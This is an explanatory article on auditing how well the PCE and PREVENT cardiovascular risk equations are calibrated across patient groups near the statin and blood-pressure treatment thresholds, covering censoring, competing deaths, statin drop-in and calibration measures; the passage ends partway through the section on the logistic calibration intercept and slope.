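# Calibration across patient groups near cardiovascular treatment thresholds

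## Cardiovascular risk scores, treatment thresholds and calibration

A cardiovascular risk score is an equation that estimates a patient's probability of a heart attack or stroke within a set period, usually ten years, from facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Doctors use these scores in primary prevention, the treatment of people who do not yet have cardiovascular disease. In the United States, guidelines from the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) set the levels of predicted risk at which doctors should discuss or recommend drugs. The same thresholds apply to everyone, which is fair only if a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group of patients. If an equation overstates risk in one group and understates it in another, the two groups reach the threshold at different levels of actual risk.

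### From a score to an offer of treatment

Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD) comes from the build-up of fatty plaque in the arteries. *2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Treatment of Blood Cholesterol* (Stone, Robinson and colleagues, 2014) includes coronary heart disease, stroke and peripheral arterial disease in the term. The risk equations count only non-fatal heart attacks, deaths from coronary heart disease, and fatal or non-fatal strokes. They leave out planned operations to open or bypass narrowed arteries, because doctors vary widely in how readily they order them. The 10-year ASCVD risk is the chance that a patient free of the disease today will have a first counted event within ten years.

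Statins, the main preventive drugs, lower LDL cholesterol, which is carried in the low-density lipoprotein particles that feed plaque. The *Guideline on the Management of Blood Cholesterol* (Grundy, Stone and colleagues, 2018) grades statin treatment by intensity. A moderate-intensity statin (such as 10 mg of atorvastatin) typically lowers LDL cholesterol by 30% to 49%, and a high-intensity one (such as 80 mg) by 50% or more. Based on the statin trials, the *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026) takes the resulting drop in ASCVD events to be 35% at moderate intensity and 45% at high intensity.

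Cutting risk by 35% prevents about 35 events among 1,000 people whose 10-year risk is 10%, but only 7 among 1,000 people whose risk is 2%. The guideline panel assumes that the chance of new diabetes, the main serious side effect, is the same at every level of cardiovascular risk. So even if a score ranks patients correctly, a rule that starts treatment at a fixed score works as intended only if the score also matches their actual risk.

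Goff, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2014) based the recommendations in *2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Assessment of Cardiovascular Risk* on matching the intensity of prevention to absolute risk, an approach that had been standard since a cardiology conference in 1996. They acknowledged that no randomised trial had tested whether screening people with any of these scores leads to fewer heart attacks and strokes. They also noted that doctors apply a group average to one person, although "no one has 10% or 20% of a heart attack". Because each patient either has the event or does not, researchers can check a score only against outcomes in a group of patients who received similar scores.

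Doctors use the risk score to begin a discussion with the patient. Grundy and colleagues ask the doctor to weigh "risk-enhancing factors" that the equation omits, including a family history of early heart disease, South Asian ancestry and premature menopause. If the decision is still uncertain, the doctor can order a scan that measures calcium in the coronary arteries. Blumenthal and colleagues keep this sequence and call it Calculate, Personalize, Reclassify. The extra steps can correct some of the score's errors, but both guidelines recommend them mainly for patients in the middle risk bands, so a patient whom the equation wrongly places in the lowest band may never receive them.

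Many people qualify for a statin without a risk score. The 2026 guideline recommends treatment for adults aged 40 to 75 with diabetes, moderate to severe chronic kidney disease or HIV, and for people with very high LDL cholesterol (190 mg/dL or more). Blumenthal and colleagues cite an estimate that, of 133 million Americans aged 40 to 75, 28 million already take a statin and another 15 million are eligible because of existing disease, diabetes or very high LDL cholesterol. For about 70 million others, eligibility could depend on estimated risk, so errors in the risk equation matter most for them.

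### The Pooled Cohort Equations and PREVENT

Goff and colleagues produced the US Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) in 2013 to replace a score from the Framingham Heart Study, which was based on an exclusively white population and predicted only coronary disease. They combined data from Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities, the Cardiovascular Health Study, CARDIA and the two Framingham cohorts. In cohort studies like these, researchers follow volunteers for years. The pooled data covered roughly 25,000 people, some born before 1930.

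The PCE cover ages 40 to 79 and use age, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, blood pressure treatment, diabetes and smoking. There are separate equations for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The cohorts included too few people from other backgrounds to support more. For everyone else, Goff and colleagues suggested the white equations, but warned in the original guideline that these might overestimate risk in Hispanic and Asian Americans.

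Their worked example shows how much the estimated risk depends on the version used. It compares four 55-year-old non-smokers without diabetes, all with total cholesterol of 213 mg/dL, HDL cholesterol of 50 mg/dL and an untreated systolic pressure of 120 mmHg. The PCE give a 10-year risk of 2.1% for the white woman, 3.0% for the Black woman, 5.3% for the white man and 6.1% for the Black man.

The AHA introduced PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events) in 2023. The review *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* reports that the equations were developed using data from 3,281,919 adults aged 30 to 79 in 25 US datasets, including both research cohorts and electronic medical records, and validated in a further 3,330,085 people from 21 other datasets. Reddy, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic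 Disparities*, report that the development sample was 13% Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian. The Asian participants alone numbered close to 100,000, about four times the entire PCE pool. However, follow-up was much shorter, averaging 4.8 years, less than half the period that the equations predict.

PREVENT has separate equations for women and men and leaves out race. The base version adds kidney function (estimated from a blood test) and current statin use to the PCE's inputs. The full version can also use haemoglobin A1c, which reflects blood sugar over recent months; albumin in the urine, a sign of kidney damage; and the patient's zip code, a proxy for social deprivation. The equations also account for competing death, the possibility that a patient dies of something else before having a cardiovascular event.

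The most important difference for an auditor is that PREVENT yields several predictions. PREVENT-ASCVD predicts the same events as the PCE, PREVENT-HF predicts heart failure, and PREVENT-CVD predicts total CVD, which combines ASCVD and heart failure. The ASCVD and total CVD versions take the same inputs, according to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*. One patient at one visit therefore has at least two PREVENT scores.

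### The thresholds since 2013

The 2013 cholesterol guideline named four groups who stood to benefit from statins. *ACC/AHA Release Updated Guideline on the Treatment of Blood Cholesterol*, a summary for family doctors, lists the fourth as people aged 40 to 75 without diabetes whose 10-year ASCVD risk is at least 7.5%. The 2018 guideline by Grundy and colleagues divided patients into named risk bands, and Guideline Central's pocket edition, *AHA Cholesterol Guidelines 2018*, lists the action for each. The 2019 primary prevention guideline kept those bands.

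Blood pressure guidance adopted PREVENT before statin guidance did. The American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025) confirms the 2025 guideline's threshold for starting drugs in stage 1 hypertension (130–139 over 80–89 mm Hg), which is a 10-year total CVD risk of 7.5% or more. In March 2026, the lipid guideline by Blumenthal and colleagues introduced PREVENT-ASCVD with thresholds of 3%, 5% and 10%.

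| Guideline | Equation and outcome | 10-year score | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol, 2013 | PCE, ASCVD | 5% to under 7.5% | Consider a statin |
| | | 7.5% or more | Offer a statin (ages 40 to 75, without diabetes) |
| Cholesterol, 2018; primary prevention, 2019 | PCE, ASCVD | 5% to under 7.5% (borderline) | Discuss risk; enhancing factors may justify a moderate-intensity statin |
| | | 7.5% to under 20% (intermediate) | Start a moderate-intensity statin if the score and enhancing factors favour it |
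| | | 20% or more (high) | Start a statin and cut LDL cholesterol by at least 50% |
| Blood pressure, 2025 | PREVENT, total CVD | Under 7.5% | In stage 1 hypertension, try lifestyle change for 3 to 6 months, then add drugs if pressure is still 130/80 or higher |
| | | 7.5% or more | In stage 1 hypertension, start drugs along with lifestyle change |
| Lipids, March 2026 | PREVENT, ASCVD | Under 3% (low) | Advise on lifestyle; a statin is reasonable in some adults under 60 |
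| | | 3% to under 5% (borderline) | Consider a moderate-intensity statin after discussion |
| | | 5% to under 10% (intermediate) | Start a statin of at least moderate intensity |
| | | 10% or more (high) | Start a high-intensity statin |

Risk scores of 7.5% and 20% are no longer the thresholds for statin treatment in the United States. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) "retires and replaces" the 2018 guideline. Most published audits of calibration at a threshold still concern the old equation and thresholds, and their results do not necessarily apply to the new ones.

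The lower thresholds reflect lower risk estimates, not a decision to treat much healthier people. PREVENT-ASCVD gives estimates 40% to 50% below those of the PCE for the same patient, so Blumenthal and colleagues treat 7.5% to under 20% on the PCE as roughly equivalent to 5% to under 10% on PREVENT-ASCVD. The blood pressure threshold changed in the same way, and Radcliffe Cardiology's *New BP Guideline Adopts PREVENT Risk Assessment* reports that the guideline's 7.5% is approximately equivalent to the previous 10%. Each panel justified its thresholds by weighing a drug's benefits against its harms.

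The 7.5% threshold has two uses that are easily confused. Until 2026, a PCE score of 7.5% for ASCVD supported prescribing a statin. Since 2025, a PREVENT score of 7.5% for total CVD has supported prescribing blood pressure drugs. A patient can be exactly at one threshold and far from the other, so any statement about error "at 7.5%" has to specify the equation and the outcome.

The thresholds also differ in how long an underestimated risk can delay treatment. For blood pressure, the score mostly determines when treatment starts. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* recommends drugs at 140/90 or above whatever the predicted risk, and from 130/80 for people with diabetes, chronic kidney disease or existing cardiovascular disease. The American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) explains that someone with stage 1 hypertension and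 a score under 7.5% still gets a drug if lifestyle change fails within 3 to 6 months. An underestimate can therefore delay blood pressure treatment by a few months, whereas a patient whose score stays too low may go years without being offered a statin. The 2026 guideline partly addresses this for younger adults. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, note that a statin is reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 with a 10-year risk under 3% if their 30-year risk reaches 10% or their LDL cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL.

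### Calibration, discrimination and calibration parity

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate of events. Suppose a score predicts a ten-year risk of 7.5% for each of 1,000 people. If the score is well calibrated at that level, about 75 of them will have an event within ten years. If only 50 do, the score overestimates their risk, and if 110 do, it underestimates it.

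Discrimination, unlike calibration, is a score's ability to rank people by risk. Researchers usually report it as the C statistic, which is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to have an event had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Halving every patient's score would leave the ranking and the C statistic unchanged, but it would make a previously well-calibrated score underestimate risk by half.

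Blumenthal and colleagues report that the two US equations, PREVENT and the PCE, discriminate about equally well for ASCVD, but PREVENT's estimates are 40% to 50% lower. They therefore cannot both be well calibrated in the same population. A validation study that reported only C statistics would miss this difference, which changes who is offered treatment at a fixed threshold.

A score can also be well calibrated overall but inaccurate within groups. For example, if 50 of 500 people in one group and 25 of 500 in another have events, a score that assigns everyone a 7.5% risk is perfectly calibrated for the two groups combined, because 75 of the 1,000 people have events. But it underestimates risk in the first group, where the true rate is 10%, and overestimates it in the second, where the rate is 5%.

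An audit therefore has to examine each group separately. It can test for good calibration in every group, or for calibration parity, which requires only that the error be equal across groups. A score that is well calibrated in every group also has parity, but a score can have parity while being miscalibrated in every group. The invented figures below show events per 1,000 people in each of two groups, all with a score of 7.5%.

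| Events in group A | Events in group B | Good calibration in both? | Calibration parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 50 | No | Yes |
| 75 | 110 | No | No |
| 50 | 100 | No | Only if the direction of error is ignored |

In the second row, the score overstates risk equally in both groups. Under the 2018 guideline, their members would have entered the intermediate band at a real risk of 5%, well below the 7.5% the panel intended. The last row is the most likely to mislead an auditor, because the error is 2.5 percentage points in each group and comparing only the sizes of the errors would show no difference. But the score overstates group A's risk and understates group B's, and at the same score members of group B face twice the risk of members of group A.

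## Choosing the groups and establishing their true event rates

Before computing any error, an auditor has to choose the groups to compare and find out how many people in each had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Counting them is difficult because some people change insurer during that time, some die of other causes, many start a statin, and some events are never recorded. Any of these can make an accurate score look wrong in one group or hide a real error.

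### Which groups to check

Most audits begin with sex and race. PREVENT leaves out race, so only outcomes can show whether its other predictors account for the differences that the PCE handled with separate equations. Deprivation and insurance are also worth checking because only the full version of PREVENT uses the patient's zip code, and no version uses insurance. Illness can also matter a great deal, and an audit by sex and race alone would miss its effect. For example, neither PREVENT nor the PCE include rheumatoid arthritis, an inflammatory disease of the joints, as a predictor. *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator* (2026) reports that patients with the disease have 2.25 times as many ASCVD events as PREVENT predicts and 1.38 times as many as the PCE predict.

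The groups also overlap. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, estimated ten-year ASCVD rates from insurance claims for 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. These are some of their groups:

| Group | People | Follow-up cut short | Estimated 10-year ASCVD rate |
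|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 3,253,609 | 82% | 10.5% |
| Asian women | 88,100 | 81% | 7.9% |
| White women | 2,144,845 | 79% | 10.2% |
| Black women | 262,559 | 78% | 12.8% |
| All men | 2,549,256 | 82% | 12.0% |
| Asian men | 77,098 | 82% | 8.7% |
| Black men | 175,585 | 79% | 15.0% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 69,360 | 78% | 18.5% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 44,092 | 77% | 25.3% |

A score that gave every woman a risk of 10.5% would overstate the average risk of Asian women by 2.6 percentage points and understate that of Black women by 2.3, but an audit by sex alone would show no error. These finer categories are still broad. "Asian" includes people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin, and many datasets have an "other" category that combines people of several races with people who declined to answer.

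Splitting patients into smaller groups makes each group's event rate less certain. If the true rate is 7.5%, the observed rate in a sample of 1,000 people will usually fall between about 5.9% and 9.1%. With 100 people the range is roughly 2% to 13%, which is too wide to tell a good score from a bad one. Two sexes, five racial categories, five levels of deprivation and diabetes status make 100 combinations, and the smallest often contain the patients an auditor most wants to know about. A sensible compromise is to choose a short list of groups in advance, report the uncertainty for each, and not treat the lack of a detectable error in a small group as proof that the score works there.

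*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) attributes unequal model performance to biological differences or to biases in society, data and algorithms. Event rates alone are not enough to tell which of these explains a difference between groups.

### Searching for groups that nobody listed

With a fixed list of groups, an auditor can only find problems in the groups someone thought to include. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes an algorithm, called an unfairness tree, to search for others. The auditor supplies the scores, the outcomes and a set of patient characteristics, and the algorithm searches for characteristics associated with differences between predictions and outcomes.

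For age, say, it lines patients up from youngest to oldest and keeps two running totals, the share of all events so far and the share of all predicted risk so far. If the score is right at every age, the two rise together. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

T = max over z of | (events among people with Z ≤ z) / (all events) − (predicted risk among people with Z ≤ z) / (all predicted risk) |

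If people under 60 account for 30% of the predicted risk but 45% of the events, the gap at age 60 is 15 percentage points. To test whether chance could produce this gap, the algorithm shuffles the outcomes among patients 500 times, keeping each outcome paired with its score, and recalculates the gap each time. It then picks the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a gap, splits the patients where the gap is largest, and repeats the search within each part. It stops when no characteristic passes a 5% significance test, corrected for the number of characteristics tried, or after five levels of splits.

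In simulations with 1,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated score, the tree raised a false alarm 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When Neher and Wolfson built in large errors, it made at least one split 94% of the time. The rate at which it identified the characteristics responsible was 92% for large errors but only 6% for small ones, and combinations of characteristics were harder to find than single ones. Events were common in these simulations, where a patient with average characteristics had a 38% risk. Heart attacks and strokes are much rarer in primary prevention, so an auditor would need many more people for the same statistical power.

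Neher and Wolfson also tried the method on 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks in the early 1990s. They tested six models that predict death within 30 days, all with similar discrimination and generally good overall calibration. One model underestimated risk in 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated risk in 5,993 US patients with less severe heart attacks. Most of the groups the trees found combined three or more characteristics, so a conventional list of groups by sex and race would not include them.

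The tree can detect unequal error between groups but cannot establish good calibration, because its test compares shares and a score that doubled everyone's risk would pass. It also picks the splits with the largest gaps, which tends to exaggerate the errors it reports. Neher and Wolfson call the estimates exploratory and checked them in held-out patients, where agreement was high. A minimum group size of 50 gave a good balance between stable results and keeping small groups. In a cardiovascular audit, the tree is best used to find candidate groups whose error the auditor then measures in new data.

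### People who leave before ten years

In the claims data that Pfohl and colleagues used, follow-up ended early for about four people in five because they left their insurer, died or started a statin. Statisticians call these people censored, meaning that nobody knows whether they would have had an event by year ten.

Suppose a group has 500 people with stable insurance and a 6% risk, and 500 with unstable insurance and a 12% risk. The true event rate is 9%. If 90% of the stably insured and 50% of the unstably insured stay under observation, and the rest leave at the start, the records will contain 27 events among 450 people and 30 among 250. Counting everyone who left as event-free gives 57 events in 1,000, or 5.7%. Dropping them gives 57 in 700, or 8.1%, which is still too low because the people at higher risk were more likely to leave.

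Inverse probability of censoring weights correct this by giving extra weight to people who stay, so that they also represent similar people who left. Each remaining person with stable insurance counts as 1/0.9 people, and each with unstable insurance as 1/0.5. The 27 events in the stable group then count as 30 and the 30 in the unstable group as 60, so the estimate is 90 in 1,000, which matches the true rate of 9%.

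In real data, people leave at different times, so each patient whose ten-year outcome is known gets a weight of 1/G(u, x), where G is the probability that someone with characteristics x is still under observation at time u. Here u is the time of the patient's event, such as a heart attack at three years, or ten years if no event has occurred by then. People who left before either point get a weight of zero, but their characteristics help to estimate G.

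The correction assumes that everyone has some chance of staying and that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who leave have the same risk as those who stay. The second assumption fails if people lose job-based insurance because their health is declining. When few people stay, each of them counts heavily in the estimate. In the claims data, each white patient with a known outcome represents about five people on average, compared with about 16 in the "other" racial category, where 94% of outcomes are missing. The estimate for that category depends on roughly 56,000 of its 880,116 members.

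### Deaths from other causes

A patient who dies of cancer in year four and one who moves to another state are both missing from the data in year ten, but only the one who moved could still have a heart attack.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, the usual method for incomplete follow-up, calculates the chance of getting through each interval without an event, using only the people still under observation, and multiplies these chances together. An analyst who treats deaths from other causes as ordinary censoring is in effect assuming that the people who died would have gone on to have events at the same rate as those still alive.

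Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people are each followed over two five-year periods. In both, 5% have a cardiovascular event in the first period, and 10% of those who remain have one in the second. The groups differ only in how many people die of other causes by the end of the first period.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the first period | 50 | 50 |
| Deaths from other causes | 200 | 20 |
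| People left for the second period | 750 | 930 |
| Events in the second period | 75 | 93 |
| True incidence over ten years | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Kaplan-Meier estimate, 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) | 14.5% | 14.5% |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is two percentage points too high in group A and almost right in group B. A score that correctly predicted 12.5% for group A and 14.3% for group B would seem to underestimate risk in group A, because more of its members die young or of other diseases.

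The remedy is the cumulative incidence function, which multiplies the event rate in each period by the share of the original group still alive and free of events, and adds the results. For group A that gives 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 12.5%. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, compared this method with Kaplan-Meier in Canadian patients hospitalised with heart failure. The estimated five-year incidence of cardiovascular death was 43.0% with Kaplan-Meier and 36.8% with the cumulative incidence function.

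Estimating the observed rate with the wrong method can also make a poorly calibrated score look accurate. Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, tested an equation for five-year risk of kidney failure in 13,489 Swedish patients. The equation ignores the competing risk of death, and its calibration appeared excellent against Kaplan-Meier estimates, which ignore it too. Against the cumulative incidence, which accounts for these deaths, the observed rate was 76% of the predicted rate. In the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the predicted risk was 81% and the observed risk was 58%. The PCE also treat death from other causes as censoring, so a Kaplan-Meier check can miss the same kind of overestimate in older patients.

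Pfohl and colleagues count both death and starting a statin as censoring. Their rates therefore estimate how many people would have an event if nobody first died of something else or started the drug.

### The mix of other causes in PREVENT

PREVENT adjusts for competing death, but Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026) argue in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* that the adjustment is too crude. The equations estimate one rate for cardiovascular events and another for death from all other causes, including cancer, lung disease, overdose, suicide and injury, then combine the two rates. Harris and colleagues write the second rate as a weighted sum, λ(t) = Σ wₖλₖ(t), where λₖ is the death rate from cause k and the weights wₖ reflect the mix of causes in the cohorts used to develop the equations.

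PREVENT's weights no longer fit if another population has a different mix of non-cardiovascular causes of death. Smoking, diabetes and obesity help to predict cancer as well as heart disease, but overdose and suicide depend more on psychiatric illness and deprivation, which PREVENT captures only in part. Harris and colleagues add that simple recalibration cannot correct this, because it changes the overall level of predicted risk without accounting for the different mix. They expect PREVENT to underestimate cardiovascular risk where overdose, suicide and injury are unusually common, as among veterans, Black patients and people in deprived areas, and to overestimate it where cancer is the main such cause, as in some Asian groups.

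Harris and colleagues say this hypothesis needs direct testing. Validations in US veterans and at Duke University's health system did find that the equations underestimated risk in Black patients, but cardiovascular risk factors missing from the equations could produce the same pattern. The Duke study also used Kaplan-Meier estimates, which overstate observed rates most in the groups with the most deaths from other causes.

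In a simulation in *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation*, Mozumder, Booth and colleagues (2025) raised only the rate of the competing event in a new population. The predicted risk of the main event became miscalibrated even though the model for that event was correct. This supports part of the argument by showing that a mismatch in competing deaths can cause errors of this general kind.

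The direction of the predicted error is harder to accept. In the table above, more deaths from other causes meant fewer cardiovascular events, so an equation that predicted too few such deaths would overestimate cardiovascular risk. PREVENT would underestimate it only by predicting too many deaths from other causes among Black patients or veterans, and Harris and colleagues give no calculation to show that it does. They also acknowledge that the effect is likely to be small in middle age. For a patient with a cardiovascular risk near 7.5% and a 5% chance of dying of something else within ten years, an equation that put the chance of other death at 10% would underestimate cardiovascular risk by only about 0.2 percentage points. The error could be larger in older patients. A first test would be to re-estimate PREVENT with cancer deaths counted separately, which Harris and colleagues think is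 possible with most of the original cohorts.

### Statins started during follow-up

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know what would happen to the patient without it. Datasets rarely show this, because many patients start the drug after researchers record their risk factors. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) is named after this problem. Excluding people who already take statins does not solve it, and neither does adding current treatment to the risk equation, as *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2021) points out.

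van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, distinguish four things that "risk" can mean when treatment may start later. It can be the chance of an event whatever treatment follows, the chance of either an event or treatment, the chance of an event before treatment begins, or the chance of an event if treatment never begins. Only the last can guide the decision to start. The others depend on how readily doctors prescribed in the original data, and they become inaccurate when prescribing changes.

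*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this matters for the US equations. The study followed 193,885 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health plan with its own hospitals and pharmacies, from 2013. Members were aged 40 to 75, with no diabetes, ASCVD or recent statin use. During follow-up, 48.8% filled at least one statin prescription. The table gives the results for the base version of PREVENT-ASCVD.

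| Score | Mean prediction, everyone | Observed, everyone | Observed, never filled a prescription | Observed, filled at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 5% to under 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| 7.5% to under 10% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| 10% or more | 12.0% | 11.6% | 17.5% | 9.3% |

PREVENT's predictions were close to the observed rates in the whole cohort but well below them in people who never took a statin. The observed rate of 8.2% is probably a misprint, since its published confidence interval runs from 8.6% to 9.9% and the event counts imply about 9.2%, so the gap in that band is probably larger. The PCE did better in people who never took a statin, predicting a rate of 6.1% in its 5% to 7.5% risk band, where the observed rate was 6.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that relying on PREVENT alone could leave people undertreated.

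However, the event rate in the never-treated group is a biased estimate of the rate without treatment. Lee and colleagues counted a person as treated only if the first prescription came before any ASCVD event. Someone who would have started a statin in year five but had a heart attack in year two therefore went into the never-treated group, while everyone in the treated group had by definition stayed free of events until they started treatment.

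Grouping people by whether they ever started treatment can by itself create a large difference in event rates. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% ten-year risk, with events spread evenly over the decade, and half of them are due to start a pill that has no effect after five years. Of the 50 events among those 500 people, 25 happen before they start the pill, so those 25 people are counted as never treated. The never-treated group then has 75 events among 525 people (14.3%), and the treated group has 25 among 475 (5.3%). The pill appears to cut risk by more than half.

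The Kaiser figures show signs of the same bias. In the 5% to 7.5% band, people who filled a prescription had less than half the event rate of those who did not. That gap is larger than the statin would be expected to produce. The 2026 lipid guideline puts the expected reduction in events from a moderate-intensity statin at about 35%, and only 11.3% of the Kaiser patients who started a statin had it for most of the follow-up. Doctors' choices add a bias in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues note that doctors tend to prescribe to patients who worry them for reasons the score leaves out, which would make the treated group look worse.

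A rough calculation gives a more plausible untreated rate. About three-quarters of people in the 5% to 7.5% band started a statin. If the drug cut their risk by 35% from the first day, the observed rate of 5.2% would correspond to about 7% without treatment. If they took it for only half the decade on average, the untreated rate would be about 6%. PREVENT predicted 6.1%. For the 7.5% to 10% band, the same calculation gives 9% to 11%, compared with a prediction of 8.6%. These estimates assume that people who started statins had the same underlying risk as those who did not, so the true rates could be higher. PREVENT probably underestimates untreated risk in this cohort, but by much less than the five-percentage-point gap in the never-treated column for the higher band.

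Another weakness of the cohort is that Lee and colleagues excluded people with less than ten years of membership unless they had died. Keeping those who died while dropping those who left alive tends to raise event rates, and may do so more in groups that change insurer often.

In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021) took the effect of statins, a 25% reduction in risk, from randomised trials rather than from a comparison of treated and untreated patients. They built it into equations for 1.7 million patients in England. At age 65, the average predicted ten-year risk rose from 17.3% to 18.5% for men and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women. Few people crossed the British treatment threshold as a result. But only about 16% of the men and 13% of the women had started a statin, so the correction should be larger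 in a population like Kaiser's. The method also assumes that statins work equally well for everyone who starts them.

Other methods use weights. Pfohl and colleagues stop following patients when they start a statin and give more weight to similar patients who remain untreated. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2018) proposes a related method for building the equation itself. These methods work only if the records contain whatever led the doctor to prescribe, including test results from after the first visit.

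A comparison between groups depends most on whether prescribing differed. Two groups might have the same 10% untreated risk, but different statin use. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second take a statin from the start, and it prevents 35% of events, their observed rates will be 7.9% and 9.3%. A score of 8.6% for everyone would seem to overestimate risk in the first group and underestimate it in the second, although it understates untreated risk by the same amount in both, and patients in both need treatment equally. An auditor should therefore report statin use by group alongside the event rates.

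### Events that never reach the record

All these methods assume that the data include every heart attack and stroke that occurs under observation. Pfohl and colleagues state that their analysis assumes outcome data are equally accurate in every group. If a database captures 90% of events in one group and 75% in another, and the true rate is 10% in both, the observed rates will be 9% and 7.5%. A well-calibrated score would then appear to overestimate risk more in the second group, and an auditor who adjusted the score to remove this difference would wrongly lower that group's predicted risk.

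Weighting for censoring cannot correct for missed events, because a patient with an unrecorded heart attack looks the same in the data as one who stayed healthy. An event can go unrecorded if the patient goes to a hospital outside the system, or dies at home and the death certificate gives a vague cause. Harris and colleagues note that death certificates contain errors and that their accuracy varies with the cause of death.

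Measured event rates also depend on how an event is defined. Lee and colleagues counted deaths from coronary disease and stroke, and counted a heart attack or stroke only if it was the main diagnosis at hospital discharge. Pfohl and colleagues accepted any diagnosis code for a heart attack or stroke and counted coronary disease as fatal if the patient died within a year of the code. About 3.4% of the Kaiser cohort had an event in ten years, compared with an estimated 10% to 12% of men and women in the insurance claims. Much of that gap comes from differences in the patients and in how the studies handled statins and deaths, but the looser definition probably contributes. An auditor can test whether events are recorded equally well across groups by linking the data to hospital and death registries, or by having clinicians review a sample of charts from each group, including charts of patients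 with no recorded event.

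## Measuring average calibration error in each group

Once an auditor has reliable event rates for each group, they can compare those rates with the predictions. Several measures do this, and the choice of measure can change which group appears to have the larger error, or whether a group appears to have any error.

The table shows why, using three invented groups. The five scores have the same distribution in each group, so the mean predicted risk is 7.55% in all three. The last three columns give each group's true event rate at each score.

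| Score | Share of each group | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| 6% | 25% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| 9% | 15% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 9.0% |
| 15% | 15% | 15.0% | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 25% | 5% | 25.0% | 33.2% | 18.8% |
| Whole group | 100% | 7.55% | 10.65% | 7.60% |

Group A is perfectly calibrated. In group B, the score understates everyone's risk. In group C, it understates risk at low scores, overstates it at high scores and is right at 9%. The event rate at score s, written g(s), follows these formulas:

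Group B: logit g(s) = 0.4 + logit s

Group C: logit g(s) = −0.694 + 0.7 × logit s

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish four levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires the average prediction to match the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too close to the average. Moderate calibration requires the event rate to match the prediction at every score. Strong calibration requires this match for every combination of predictor values, which they consider unachievable in practice. The model lacks mean calibration in Group B, while in Group C it has almost exact mean calibration but lacks weak calibration.

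### Signed average error and the ratio of observed to predicted risk

The simplest measure is the signed average error, the mean predicted risk minus the observed event rate:

signed average error = (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)

Here n is the number of people in the group, sᵢ is person i's score, and yᵢ is 1 if they had an event and 0 if not. If follow-up is incomplete, each person counts in proportion to their censoring weight. The error is zero in group A, −3.10 percentage points in group B and −0.05 points in group C.

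The same two averages also give a ratio. Van Calster and colleagues divide observed events by expected events (O/E), so a value above 1 means that the score underestimates risk. O/E is 1.41 in group B and 1.01 in group C. Other papers divide predicted by observed risk, which gives 0.71 for group B. The figure of 2.25 for PREVENT in rheumatoid arthritis is an O/E ratio, and its inverse is 0.44. The convention for signed errors also varies. Neher and Wolfson subtract the prediction from the outcome, so their positive values mean underestimation. An auditor who combines results from several papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

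A ratio can also make a small error look large. An O/E of 1.41 means 3.1 extra events per 100 people in group B, but only 0.8 per 100 in a group with a mean predicted risk of 2%. The benefit of a statin depends on absolute risk, so the difference in percentage points is more useful for treatment decisions.

Neither measure detects the problem in group C, because underestimates at low scores cancel overestimates at high ones. Someone in that group with a score of 25% has a true risk of 18.8%, but the group's average error is close to zero.

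### The logistic intercept and slope

To find out whether predictions have the right spread, statisticians fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the logit of the score:

logit P(y = 1) = a + b × logit s

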